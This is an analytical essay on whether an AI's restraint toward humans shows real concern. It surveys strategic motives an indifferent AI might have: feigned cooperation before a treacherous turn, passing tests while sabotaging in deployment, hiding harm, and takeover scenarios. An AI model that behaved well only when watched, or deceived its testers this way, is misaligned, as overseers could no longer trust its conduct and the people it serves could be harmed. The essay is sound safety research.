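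Another commenter thought that "most goals" was the wrong thing to measure. There are many ways to assign probabilities to possible goals, and the commenter argued that the only one that isn't arbitrary is to weight each goal by how often the training companies actually use would produce it. This objection applies to Gallow's random Sia as much as to Bostrom. It also makes the chance that an indifferent AI would spare the town partly an empirical question, because that chance depends on which indifferent AIs are likely to exist.

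*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines leading defences of the convergence thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking. It concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the prediction that AIs will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. Premise 1 requires only a weaker version, in which an AI that already has a job to do prefers the method that uses fewer resources, whether or not it seeks power over anyone.

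Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one kind of account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. By that standard, saving 40 million dollars promotes the goal of making 32 paperclips, but it raises the probability of success by only the one in a million from the earlier example. An account that ignored such small increases would give this AI no reason to prefer the town site.

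*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, arguing that abandoning a goal is not in itself instrumentally irrational. This objection doesn't affect Premise 1, which concerns what an AI does with the goals it has now. But if AIs have no reason to keep their goals, an observer who correctly infers concern from an AI's restraint today can't assume that the concern will last.

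Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that a desire for power may not be strong enough to make an AI seek human extinction. They compare AIs to states, which seek power but do not obliterate all their competitors. They suggest this may be because states give at least a little weight to the welfare of people in other states. An AI that held back for that reason would not be indifferent to humans, so it would not be an exception to premise 1. The restraint argument is meant to detect AIs of this kind.

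Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. By Christiano's estimates, these agents would also gain the least from killing people. If such an AI spared humanity, an observer could be fairly confident that it wanted resources, but would learn little about whether its objective concerned humans unless the AI cared about differences in resources as small as one part in a billion.

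## Reasons for an indifferent AI to spare humans

An AI that gives humans no weight may still have reasons to leave them alone, which challenges premise 4 of the restraint argument, that no other reason explains the AI's choice as well as concern for the residents does. The AI may fear humans, need their work or want their trust, or it may expect someone else to reward it for their survival. Unlike an impact penalty, which is part of an AI's objective, these reasons make human survival a means to some other end, so the restraint lasts only as long as human survival serves that end.

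### Fear of retaliation or shutdown

In the earlier worked example, the destructive method costs 1 unit and the careful method 3 (a unit is 20 million dollars), and an indifferent AI with β = 2 chooses the careful method 1.8 per cent of the time. Suppose that levelling the town also carries a 5 per cent risk that an army destroys the AI's whole project, which is worth 100 units. The expected loss is 5 units, so the destructive method is now worth −6 to the indifferent AI and the careful one is still worth −3. Multiplying the gap of 3 by β gives odds of e^6, about 403 to 1, in favour of the careful method. The indifferent AI therefore spares the town 99.8 per cent of the time, about as often as an AI with ρ = 1.

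An observer often can't tell whether an AI faces such a threat. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many indifferent AIs face one. The observer in this table starts with a 1 per cent probability that the AI has ρ = 1.

| Share of indifferent AIs that face the threat | Chance that an indifferent AI spares the town | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ρ = 1 after a careful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
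| None | 1.8% | 56 | 36% |
| One in ten | 12% | 8.6 | 8% |
| Half | 51% | 2.0 | 2% |
| All | 99.8% | 1.0 | 1% |

If half of indifferent AIs face this threat, sparing the town is hardly evidence that an AI's objective concerns humans. Even one in ten is enough to remove most of the evidence's strength, because the AIs under threat then make up most of the indifferent ones that spare the town. The threat of shutdown has the same effect, except that the AI would lose everything it could have achieved if people had left it running.

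If an indifferent AI spares people only to avoid retaliation, its restraint depends on whether anyone can retaliate. It would spare a village protected by an army and destroy a larger one that had no such protection, while an AI concerned for people would have more reason to spare the larger village. This restraint can also weaken quickly, because a few more defences around the AI's data centres could cut the risk of losing the project from 5 per cent to 2 or even 1. The indifferent AI in the example spares the town only half the time when the risk is 2 per cent, and 12 per cent of the time when it is 1 per cent.

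An indifferent AI would also accept a loss to hide the harm. Suppose that for 1 extra unit the AI could make the town's destruction look like the result of a burst dam, with no risk of retaliation. Killing the residents secretly is worth −2 to an indifferent AI, compared with −3 for the careful method, so it chooses the careful method only 12 per cent of the time. If an AI spares the town although it had this option, the likelihood ratio is 8.4, even if every indifferent AI fears the army. An observer should therefore ask whether the AI could have hidden the harm.

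### The treacherous turn

An AI may also spare people to win their trust. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and openly pursues its own goals once it is strong enough.

Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless cars have fewer accidents and military robots cause less collateral damage as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in an isolated environment, find that it cooperates better with each improvement, and release it. The trend was real, but it came from AIs that had no better option than to cooperate, so the researchers could not infer from it what an AI would do once it had a better option.

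*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes two abilities an AI might gain. Being able to take what it wants by force makes trade less attractive, and being able to resist people who try to switch it off or change its goals removes a reason to seem friendly. The AI might gain these abilities at different times, so its treatment of people could worsen in stages.

The prospect of controlling resources later can make an indifferent AI pay far more for restraint than fear of one army would. Suppose a reputation for kindness raises its chance of eventually controlling resources worth 100,000 units by one percentage point. The reputation is then worth 1,000 units, or 20 billion dollars, so the AI would pay an extra 40 million dollars to protect it. It would also avoid harms that nobody would punish, as long as somebody might hear of them. It would behave differently from an AI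 whose objective concerns humans only where no one whose trust it needed could find out, or once it no longer needed anyone's trust.

Bostrom adds two variations that are harder to detect. In one, the AI doesn't care whether it survives, because it expects its makers to give the next AI a similar goal. It might malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it trust its successor more. In the other, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful and making money, but later it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI need not deceive anyone before then. An observer who inferred from its earlier behaviour that its objective concerned the sponsor would be right, but the sponsor would still be harmed.

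### What tests can reveal about a strategic AI

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) calculated what a company could learn by testing an AI that may be planning to misbehave once it is in use. In their example, the company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it detects no sabotage, uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. The prior probability that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once in use, is 50 per cent.

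If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing every test, so a clean record would be close to proof of good intentions. But if the assistant can recognise tests, it can write secure code in all of them and insecure code afterwards, so a clean record provides no evidence about its objective.

Suppose instead that the assistant can't tell a test from a real task, but can choose how often to sabotage. If it gains only from sabotage in real use, its best strategy is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. This gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it goes on to add about ten security holes to the company's software. An aligned assistant always passes, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.37, or about 2.7. A clean record therefore raises the probability that the assistant is aligned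 from 50 to 73 per cent.

More tests barely change this ratio. With 10,000 tests, the misaligned assistant would sabotage about one task in 10,000 and still have about a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. It would do less damage in use, but the company would learn almost nothing more about its objective. Similarly, an AI that could never be sure whether anyone was watching might spare nearly every town, and its long record would still be only modest evidence of concern for humans.

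Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees proof of whether it is in a test or in real use. If such proof is common in real use, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that proof, in which case more tests cannot expose it. Similarly, an AI that expects to know for certain when humans have lost the power to stop it can wait until then, so its earlier treatment of people is weak evidence of how it will treat them afterwards.

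An AI could learn to show restraint only when observed, without planning to deceive anyone. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment with evolving digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent rapid replication by checking the replication rate during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in the others. Training that rewards restraint only where trainers can see it might likewise produce an AI that shows restraint only there.

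### Human labour and human data

An AI that humans cannot threaten may still need them. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an online post, argues that an AI whose only goal is to learn and grow would protect people because they maintain the electricity and electronics it runs on. Such an AI might even step in to prevent nuclear war. The post compares this to people breeding and feeding cattle for meat.

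A commenter on the post found the comparison alarming. Farmers starve ageing hens to increase egg production and kill male chicks at birth because they will never lay eggs. An AI that kept people for their labour might breed them to be good at repairs but unable to think critically, and kill anyone it had no use for.

An AI that spares humans because it needs their labour would therefore protect them in proportion to their usefulness. It would look after engineers and power-station workers, but have no reason to spend 40 million dollars on a town of pensioners unless the workers would otherwise stop working in protest. The best place to look for concern is in how the AI treats people who can't work and whom no worker would miss. The AI would lose this motive once robots could do the same work with fewer resources, which might happen before it stopped fearing humans or long after.

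Humans may remain useful to an AI for longer as a source of information than as labour. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, another online post, treats intelligence as the ability to compress the world into a compact model of its patterns. On this view, an AI learns nothing new from its own simulations because they only unfold patterns it already has, so it needs complexity from outside, and human civilisation is the richest known source. Even a paperclip maximiser might preserve humanity in case something it learned from people helped it defeat a rival that maximised screwdrivers.

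A commenter asked how likely a flourishing human society was, of all possible arrangements of matter, to produce the most useful surprises. People forced to be creative, specially bred organisms or a well-designed chaotic machine might do better. The post's author replied that interference would contaminate the data, much as text written by one language model contaminates the training of the next. This is a reason not to disturb people, but it doesn't show that undisturbed people are the best source of data. On the other post, a commenter worried that a curious AI would learn all it could from happy humans and then put them in awful but new situations.

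An AI that left people alone in order to study them would observe a flood or a famine without helping, whereas an AI concerned for people would try to help. The studying AI would also have less use for a town that closely resembled one it had already studied. It would stop leaving people alone once it had learned what it wanted, or had recorded them in enough detail that it no longer needed them.

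An AI that can't yet tell whether humans will be useful may spare them for now. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), a text addressed to AIs, offers about 40 arguments for sparing humanity. One is that extinction is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still kill them later. This is a sensible reason to wait, but only until the AI has settled its doubts. It also doesn't require keeping people alive if the AI could bring them back later, for example from frozen bodies.

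### Care and compensation after a takeover

Greenblatt's forum post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) considers AIs that have already seized effectively all power, so that human retaliation no longer matters. He expects such AIs to kill everyone if they have no motive to keep people alive, but like Christiano he thinks even a slight motive might be enough for them to spare people. He divides the possible motives into two kinds. The AIs may care intrinsically about humans, at least a little, or others with power may compensate them for keeping humans alive.

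Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85 per cent chance of at least a small motive to spare humans from one source or the other, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, be locked in an industrial race, or never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance (85 per cent times 80 per cent) that a small motive exists and is enough. He accounts separately for AIs that want to kill people and for deaths during the takeover itself. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

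In the comments, Greenblatt gives two estimates that are important for the restraint argument. He estimates a 35 per cent chance that the AIs care intrinsically enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He also estimates a 75 per cent chance that compensation would give them reason to spend that much, provided that they care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

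Suppose these two figures are independent and the condition on the second is met. If AIs spare humanity if and only if they have at least one of these motives, humanity survives 84 per cent of the time, and survival raises the probability that the AIs care intrinsically only from 35 to 42 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Greenblatt agrees that the two motives are correlated, because evidence about whether humans would pay to rescue others is also evidence about whether AIs would care. A sceptic who gave intrinsic care a probability of 25 per cent and compensation only 5 per cent would expect to die but, if they survived, would raise their probability of intrinsic care to 87 per cent. The AIs' restraint is therefore stronger evidence about their objectives for observers who think outside compensation is less likely.

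Commenters disputed both motives. One argued that caring slightly about something doesn't lead an agent to spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, if preserving the Earth means losing one galaxy out of billions, an AI that would rather have the galaxy will take it. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of care that does lead an agent to make small sacrifices when a decision comes up. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter still thought this kind of care was a poor fit for an AI trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle the matter.

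The same commenter observed that plans with many steps give an AI many chances to abandon a slight preference. In the worked example, an AI with ρ = 0.3 spares the town 88 per cent of the time. If it decided again each year, with independent errors, the town would survive ten years only 28 per cent of the time.

One commenter thought, much as Soares does, that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would want to kill most people during a takeover for its own safety. Greenblatt answered that coups among humans are often surprisingly bloodless, that mass killing could provoke a stronger response from an enemy the AI could otherwise outgrow, and that the AI might need human allies for a while. Others objected that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to govern, and an AI may not want that. If Greenblatt is right, restraint during a takeover is weak evidence of concern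 for humans, because an indifferent AI would often have strategic reasons to avoid bloodshed too.

### Payment from other civilisations

The compensation Greenblatt has in mind could come from aliens whom the AI eventually meets and who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It could also come through acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and a civilisation too far away ever to contact it wants humans to survive. The civilisation could make paperclips in its own region on behalf of any AI that it predicts would spare its makers. If the AI predicts this policy, it has a reason to spare humans.

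*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* disputes Nate Soares's argument that decision theory will not save humanity in this way. A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that, of the civilisations that might compensate an AI, some would want humans in a zoo or an untouched copy of humanity in storage, and some might want humans only as curiosities. An AI that wanted to keep its options open might scan everyone's brain and offer the scans to all of them. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising for the highest bidder to want something nearly as bad for humans as death, and that keeping people physically alive would take few more resources than scanning them.

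An AI with this motive would do what the civilisation it was trading with wanted, which might not be what people wanted. It would stop sparing humans if it concluded that nobody was offering anything in return, or if someone offered more for another use of the Earth. If it took care to preserve human bodies or brain scans but ignored what people asked for, an observer might suspect that it was preserving them for trade. But if the civilisation cared about human welfare and could predict the AI in detail, the AI would treat people exactly as a caring AI would for as long as the trade lasted. Its behaviour would then not reveal which motive it had, so an observer would have to examine how it reached its decisions.

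### Suspicion of a simulated test

An AI might also spare people because it suspects its world is a simulation and that someone is judging its behaviour. According to Turchin, Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 to use this suspicion to protect humanity. Nelson publicly promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulations.

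A weak suspicion can be enough. If the AI in the worked example thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is in such a test, and it would lose 500 units by being switched off, its expected loss from levelling the town is 5 units. This equals its expected loss from the army, so it again chooses the careful method 99.8 per cent of the time.

Turchin considers two objections familiar from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The AI might make it a policy to ignore small chances of large rewards, since otherwise anyone could exploit it with invented threats. Or it might decide that the chances cancel out, because a simulator could just as well reward it for killing people. Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation may be well above half, and that sparing people is safer because it is reversible. But an AI that thinks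 it is probably in a simulation still needs a reason to believe that the simulators want humans to live.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes that developers teach an AI a worldview that is meant to give it a reason to spare humans. In this worldview, simulators run the world to train human minds, so if humanity died out they would have no further use for the world, and the AI would end with it. Habdank contrasts this with Bostrom's "anthropic capture", in which an AI with modest goals behaves as it expects its simulators to reward. He also cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, care less about others. Belief in a simulation alone could therefore make an AI either kinder or crueller. The paper proposes experiments, and Habdank accepts that a model that behaves well because it believes someone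 is watching will do so only while the belief lasts.

An AI with this motive would act on its best guess about what the simulators were testing. It might spare people if it thought the test was about kindness, but level the town if it thought the test was about efficiency. It would stop holding back if it became convinced that its world was real, perhaps because simulating everything it had built would require implausibly large computers. People would find it very hard to design a test that ruled this motive out, because they can remove every human witness but can't prove to the AI that nobody is watching from outside the universe.

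### Pooling and separating

Economists who study signalling ask what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour when only the agent knows its type. Types "pool" when they all behave alike, so an observer can't tell from behaviour which type an agent is, and "separate" when they behave differently. An indifferent AI that spares a town because it fears the army pools with an AI that spares it because it cares about people.

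We can tell them apart by increasing how much an AI gives up when it shows restraint. In the next table, every AI faces an expected loss of 5 units if it levels the town, and the rows differ only in how much more it gives up by using the careful method. An AI with ρ = 1 spares the town almost every time in all five rows.

| Extra cost of the careful method | In dollars | Chance that a frightened, indifferent AI spares the town | Likelihood ratio |
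|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 million | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 80 million | 88% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 100 million | 50% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 120 million | 12% | 8.4 |
| 8 | 160 million | 0.2% | about 400 |

The evidence becomes strong once the AI gives up clearly more by holding back than it would lose through punishment. To judge this, the observer needs only an upper limit on what the AI could lose, not knowledge of exactly what it fears. But when restraint means giving up more than 15 units, even the AI with ρ = 1 levels the town more often than not, so the two types pool again, with both usually destroying it.

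Within practical limits, an observer couldn't expose an AI that was planning a treacherous turn by increasing what it must give up to spare the town. If the AI valued people's trust at 1,000 units, it would give up far more to spare the town than the AI with ρ = 1 would. To tell the two apart, the observer needs a choice that can't affect the AI's reputation. Restraint is therefore most informative when the AI must give up a lot, when it believes nobody will ever know of its restraint, and when nobody could punish it if they did know.

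Humans may be able to see a choice that the AI wrongly believes is unobserved, either through hidden recordings or by later finding evidence that the AI didn't anticipate. But this only works if the AI is very sure that no one is watching. If it would lose 100 units if exposed, a 5 per cent suspicion that someone is watching is enough to make the indifferent AI spare the town 99.8 per cent of the time. A more capable AI is more likely to think of hidden cameras, and an AI that knows people use them has reason to suspect one everywhere.

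It would be easier for humans to witness a choice they couldn't punish. If an AI gained complete control and still gave something up to spare people, those people would see this, and fear of humans could no longer explain it. But this evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to give the AI that much power. Before then, humans could see such a choice only on a small scale, where an AI has complete power over a few people and gains little from anybody's trust.

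Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that even an AI that became the most powerful agent in the solar system might expect to meet its equals elsewhere, and could treat life on Earth well as a signal to them. An observer can't rule out this explanation, but can ask how many indifferent AIs would find it a good enough reason to give up what this one gave up. If only one in ten would, the likelihood ratio in the original example is still about 8.6.

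### An AI that rewrites its own objective

Strategic restraint and concern for humans have so far been rival explanations, but Miller and colleagues describe how restraint could turn into concern. An AI that wants to be trusted might actually change its objective to become an agent that others are right to trust.

They start with an AI that would benefit if Alice treated it well, so it promises to reward her afterwards. But once she has treated it well, paying the reward would be a pure loss to the AI. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that breaking the promise would be worse for it than paying, Alice would believe the promise. The AI would then be better off even by its old objective.

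In one story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, so it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It later adds human flourishing and gives each of the three goals a third of the weight. Both changes increase the number of paperclips it expects to make. Because of these changes, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

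Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the AI expects that changing its objective would serve the old one better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its objective. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would not meet the second condition and would have no reason to change its objective. The mechanism is therefore more likely to apply to AIs that depend on others for a long time.

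After rewriting itself, this AI has a human-regarding objective, because it values human flourishing for its own sake. This is true even though it acquired the objective for strategic reasons, just as a person who befriends a neighbour for convenience may later care about the neighbour. If the threat that prompted the change disappeared, an indifferent AI that had only been afraid would, in the worked example, go back to sparing the town 1.8 per cent of the time, while one that had rewritten itself to have ρ = 1 would spare it almost always. But the AI may not choose so high a ρ, because its old objective gives it no reason to adopt more concern than it needs to gain people's trust.

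The new objective may also not last. By its old standard, the AI would do better still if it changed only temporarily, and Miller and colleagues imagine it hiding a virus in its code that restores the old objective later. The changed AI would not want this, so it would search its code for such a virus. It might also rewrite itself again to please more powerful partners. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser agrees to value thumbtacks as well, then meets a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. Under threat of war, it adopts that AI's objective and comes to hate paperclips. Concern for humans could disappear in the same way if the AI's later partners disliked humans, unless it had also bound itself not to make such changes.

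The possibility that an AI would change its objective to earn people's trust gives the restraint argument only limited support, because it requires that people can observe the objective. If they can observe it well enough to reward a real change, they can check directly whether the AI is concerned with humans and don't need to infer this from its sparing a town. If they can see only its behaviour, the AI can earn the same trust by imitating the change, which serves its old objective better than actually changing.

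## Different ways an objective can involve humans

An observer who has ruled out fear, trade and every other strategic motive may conclude that the AI's objective gives the town's residents some weight, but still not know what the AI values about them. It may value their happiness, or only that 2,000 humans exist, in which case it could keep them in cages.

To test whether an objective is human-regarding, imagine two complete histories of the world that differ only in what happens to human minds, and ask whether the objective ranks them equally. Let m stand for what happens to human minds and x for everything else. An objective with utility function U is human-regarding if

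U(x, m) ≠ U(x, m′)

for at least one x and one pair m and m′. A paperclip maximiser fails the test, because two histories with the same paperclips have the same value to it whether people spend them in joy or in agony.

The histories have to be complete because otherwise instrumental reasons would affect the ranking. An AI that needs electricians only to keep the power on would prefer that they live. But if both histories contain the same supply of electricity, whether the electricians live no longer affects this AI's ranking.

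Nobody can make this comparison in practice, since a change in someone's mind also changes their brain and usually their behaviour. An observer can only approximate it with cases where a mental state leaves few other traces, such as the earlier example of an hour of pain with no lasting effects.

The test can also give a positive result for the wrong reason. An AI that values symmetrical objects might rank two histories differently because a brain is slightly more symmetrical in one of them, even though the AI doesn't care about minds themselves. Gallow's Sia, whose desires are random, would almost certainly pass too, because she hardly ever values two worlds equally. The observer therefore also needs to know which changes to human minds matter to the AI, how much, and in which direction.

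### What the AI might value about people

One former resident, Ana, can illustrate the possibilities. She has moved abroad and will never hear from the town again, but she wants its old mill to stay standing.

Suppose Ana wants a mill to stay standing but will never learn what happens to it. An AI that values her welfare, in the sense of how she feels, prefers a history in which she is happier, even if the mill is gone. If the AI instead values satisfied preferences, it matters whether the mill stands. Now suppose the mill stands in two histories and Ana feels the same in both, but in one she no longer wants it to stand. Of these two AIs, only the one that values satisfied preferences can rank the histories differently.

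Suppose the AI moves Ana to a new house, and she ends up equally content whether or not it asked her first. Only an AI that values consent would prefer to have asked. If she thanks the AI in one history and keeps the same feelings to herself in the other, an AI that values approval prefers the first.

| What the objective values | What the AI protects | What it would sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | How well people's lives go | Their wishes, when these conflict with their good |
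| Satisfied preferences | Whatever people want | Their health, if they want something harmful |
| Consent | People's right to refuse | The welfare of those who refuse |
| Approval | Praise and other signs of satisfaction | Honesty, and the real conditions behind the signs |
| The mere existence of humans | Enough living people | Their freedom and comfort |
| Human suffering | People's ability to suffer | Everything that makes their lives bearable |

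A real objective could mix these pure cases. Some of them also allow manipulation. An AI that values satisfied preferences, for example, may find it easier to change what people want than to give them what they want now, unless its objective counts only the preferences they already had.

An AI that values welfare may still fail to protect the people now living in the town. If its objective is the total welfare of all humans, it could increase that total by replacing 2,000 residents with 3,000 happier people. To protect a resident such as Ana, it has to value how her own life goes, or at least give existing people a claim that benefits to new people can't outweigh.

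Sparing the town is compatible with every objective in the table if the only alternative is to kill everyone and the residents have not agreed to die. To tell the objectives apart, the observer needs to know which other methods the AI turned down. Suppose the AI in the worked example could also lock the residents in a windowless warehouse and level the empty town. This would cost 1.5 units, compared with 1 for the destructive method and 3 for the careful one, and would lower the residents' welfare by 8 but kill nobody.

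An AI with ρ = 1, where ρ is the weight it gives to human welfare, values the warehouse at −9.5 and the careful method at −3, so it still leaves people in their homes almost every time. Another AI values only the residents' existence and would lose 10 units if they died. It values the warehouse at −1.5, and at β = 2 it leaves people in their homes only 4.7 per cent of the time. Without the warehouse, both AIs would leave people in their homes almost every time. With it, the AI that values welfare is about 21 times as likely to do so as the AI that values only existence.

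### An AI that waits for consent

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story published under the name Iceman, describes an AI that is much more restrained in some ways than in others. According to the story's entry on TV Tropes, a website about storytelling conventions, a games company run by an AI expert called Hanna builds the AI, CelestAI, to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Hanna gives CelestAI the goal of satisfying everybody's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI invents a way to upload human minds into the game, where people live as ponies, but the process destroys their original bodies.

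CelestAI is not allowed to upload anyone without their consent. Most people eventually agree, but the last man on Earth refuses and dies of other causes. She starts turning the planet into computing hardware only after his death. She then does the same to the rest of the universe, destroying species that don't meet her programmed definition of a human. She uploads one alien species that does meet it, although most people would not call its members human.

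An observer who didn't know CelestAI's instructions could learn a good deal about them from this behaviour. She waits decades for one planet's matter although she could have uploaded everyone by force, so indifference is a poor explanation. So is fear, since by then nobody can threaten her. She doesn't spare the planets or the other species, as she would under an impact penalty, and concern for minds of every kind would also have protected those species. She holds back from only one act, uploading someone who has not agreed, and only for one category of beings. This suggests a rule requiring consent from anyone who meets a definition of "human".

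TV Tropes reports that the rule does not require CelestAI to get informed consent, and that saying the right words counts however little the speaker understands. She apparently gets Lars, an employee of the company, drunk to make him easier to persuade. She may not coerce people directly, but she arranges events so that they are likely to agree.

The test shows that this rule, oddly, depends on what humans say and only indirectly on what they think. Changing Ana's understanding but not her words makes no difference to whether the upload is permissible, while changing her words from "no" to "yes" makes it permissible. An observer who had seen CelestAI accept a thousand refusals might have thought she respected people's autonomy, and would have had no evidence otherwise until Lars's evening.

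CelestAI's behaviour also doesn't show whether she values consent or is merely limited by it. If she values it, she has a reason to stop another AI from uploading people by force, but if it only limits her own actions, she might let the other AI go ahead and welcome the result. In the story she does destroy rival AIs, but they threaten humanity in other ways, so we can't tell from this whether she values consent.

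Except where consent is concerned, she can seem indifferent to people who refuse to upload. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal* describes her letting a man die instead of giving him medical aid, and suggests that this could be the best strategy for persuading him to upload. That could follow from a goal of satisfying his values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treatment would give him a few more years on Earth, worth 1 unit to her objective, and that an upload would be worth 1,000. Treatment then lowers the expected value if it reduces the chance that he agrees by more than 0.1 percentage points. An AI can therefore abandon a person to put pressure on him even when it has a very strong interest in him.

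The story can illustrate the inference but isn't evidence of how real AIs behave, because its author chose both the objective and the behaviour. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) states that no system built by then resembled CelestAI, since none had the kind of utility function the story assumes. An AI with less tidy goals might show restraint in some cases and not others, without following any rule an observer could state.

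### Symmetry and farm animals

Some AI researchers have hoped that an AI that didn't care about human welfare would still keep humans around because they served one of its other interests. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI pioneer, believed that an AI that preferred simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying things. The AI company xAI planned to make its AI value truth and curiosity, expecting that it would then value humans as a source of both.

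Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that loves symmetry, a word they chose because it has less emotional appeal than "truth" or "beauty". Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and humans make car wheels, which are more symmetrical. But the AI could rearrange the atoms in human bodies into something even more symmetrical, and replace human industry with factories that make symmetrical objects faster.

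They then suppose that the AI has an unusual idea of symmetry by which humans score extremely well. Even so, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, and the AI could clone the best specimen or breed better ones. It would also have no reason to let them wander about, because it could keep more of them in a given space, with fewer resources, on something like a farm.

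Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with chickens. People had no better source of eggs than hens, but kept them in miserable conditions because that produced the most eggs for the money. Farmers also bred chickens for meat until some had breasts so heavy that they couldn't walk. People's dependence on animals may also end, since companies are trying to make beef without cows. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for an AI to keep people alive and well, "it has to care about us at least a little".

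In the ordinary version of the example, the AI's interest in symmetry is not human-regarding, because a sufficiently symmetrical statue would satisfy it as well as a person would. In the version where only humans have the right kind of symmetry, the objective depends on humans but gives no weight to how they feel. An observer who saw this AI spare a town and inferred that its objective involved the residents would be right, but the AI could still put those residents on the farm.

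An AI that wanted art and interesting ideas would treat people well only as far as doing so was an efficient way to get more of these things. A supporter of xAI's approach might reply that it would treat them well because contented people produce better art and more interesting ideas, but an increase in productivity isn't always enough. Suppose an AI wants as many new songs as possible and has 20 million dollars a year to spend. A person who receives 10,000 dollars a year writes 10 songs, and one who receives 20,000 writes 15. The AI can support 2,000 people at the lower level and get 20,000 songs, or 1,000 at the higher level and get 15,000. It chooses the lower level, even though comfort makes people more productive. It would have a reason to double its spending on each person only if that at least doubled their output.

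However, people's wellbeing doesn't always require the AI itself to care about them, since care by somebody else can be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point about chickens, whose conditions sometimes improve because some people care about them and pressure the farms. An AI that gives humans no weight could likewise treat them well because a civilisation it trades with cares about them, as in the previous section.

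An AI with an impact penalty might also leave healthy and free people as they were, and so might one whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk. Neither would have much reason to cure those people if they fell ill.

The farm argument is much stronger when an AI controls everything people depend on and keeps looking for better ways to achieve its goal. People's food, space and freedom then compete with other uses, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the arrangement that best served some unrelated goal was also good for them. The claim seems right for such an AI, provided it allows for the possibility that people are cared for by someone whose wishes the AI has reason to respect.

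Even then, a little care may not be enough: the AI with ρ = 0.1 usually levelled the town.

### Hostility and near misses

An objective can also depend on humans in the wrong direction, which corresponds to a negative ρ. Restraint is evidence that an AI doesn't want people dead, but it doesn't rule out hostility, because an AI that wants people to suffer has to keep them alive.

The earlier example of 1,000 AIs left out hostile ones. Suppose 100 of the AIs give humans positive weight, 890 are indifferent and 10 want humans to suffer. If 80 per cent of the first group, 10 per cent of the second and 80 per cent of the third spare the town, that makes 80, 89 and 8 AIs respectively. The town's survival then raises the probability of concern from 10 to 45 per cent, and of this kind of hostility from 1 to 4.5 per cent. The important evidence is then how the AI treats the survivors.

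Few people would deliberately build an AI that aims to make humans suffer. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, is more concerned about what he calls a "near miss", in which designers try to give an AI human values and get them almost right. A paperclip maximiser would probably just kill people, whereas an AI with nearly human values might fill the universe with creatures that can suffer.

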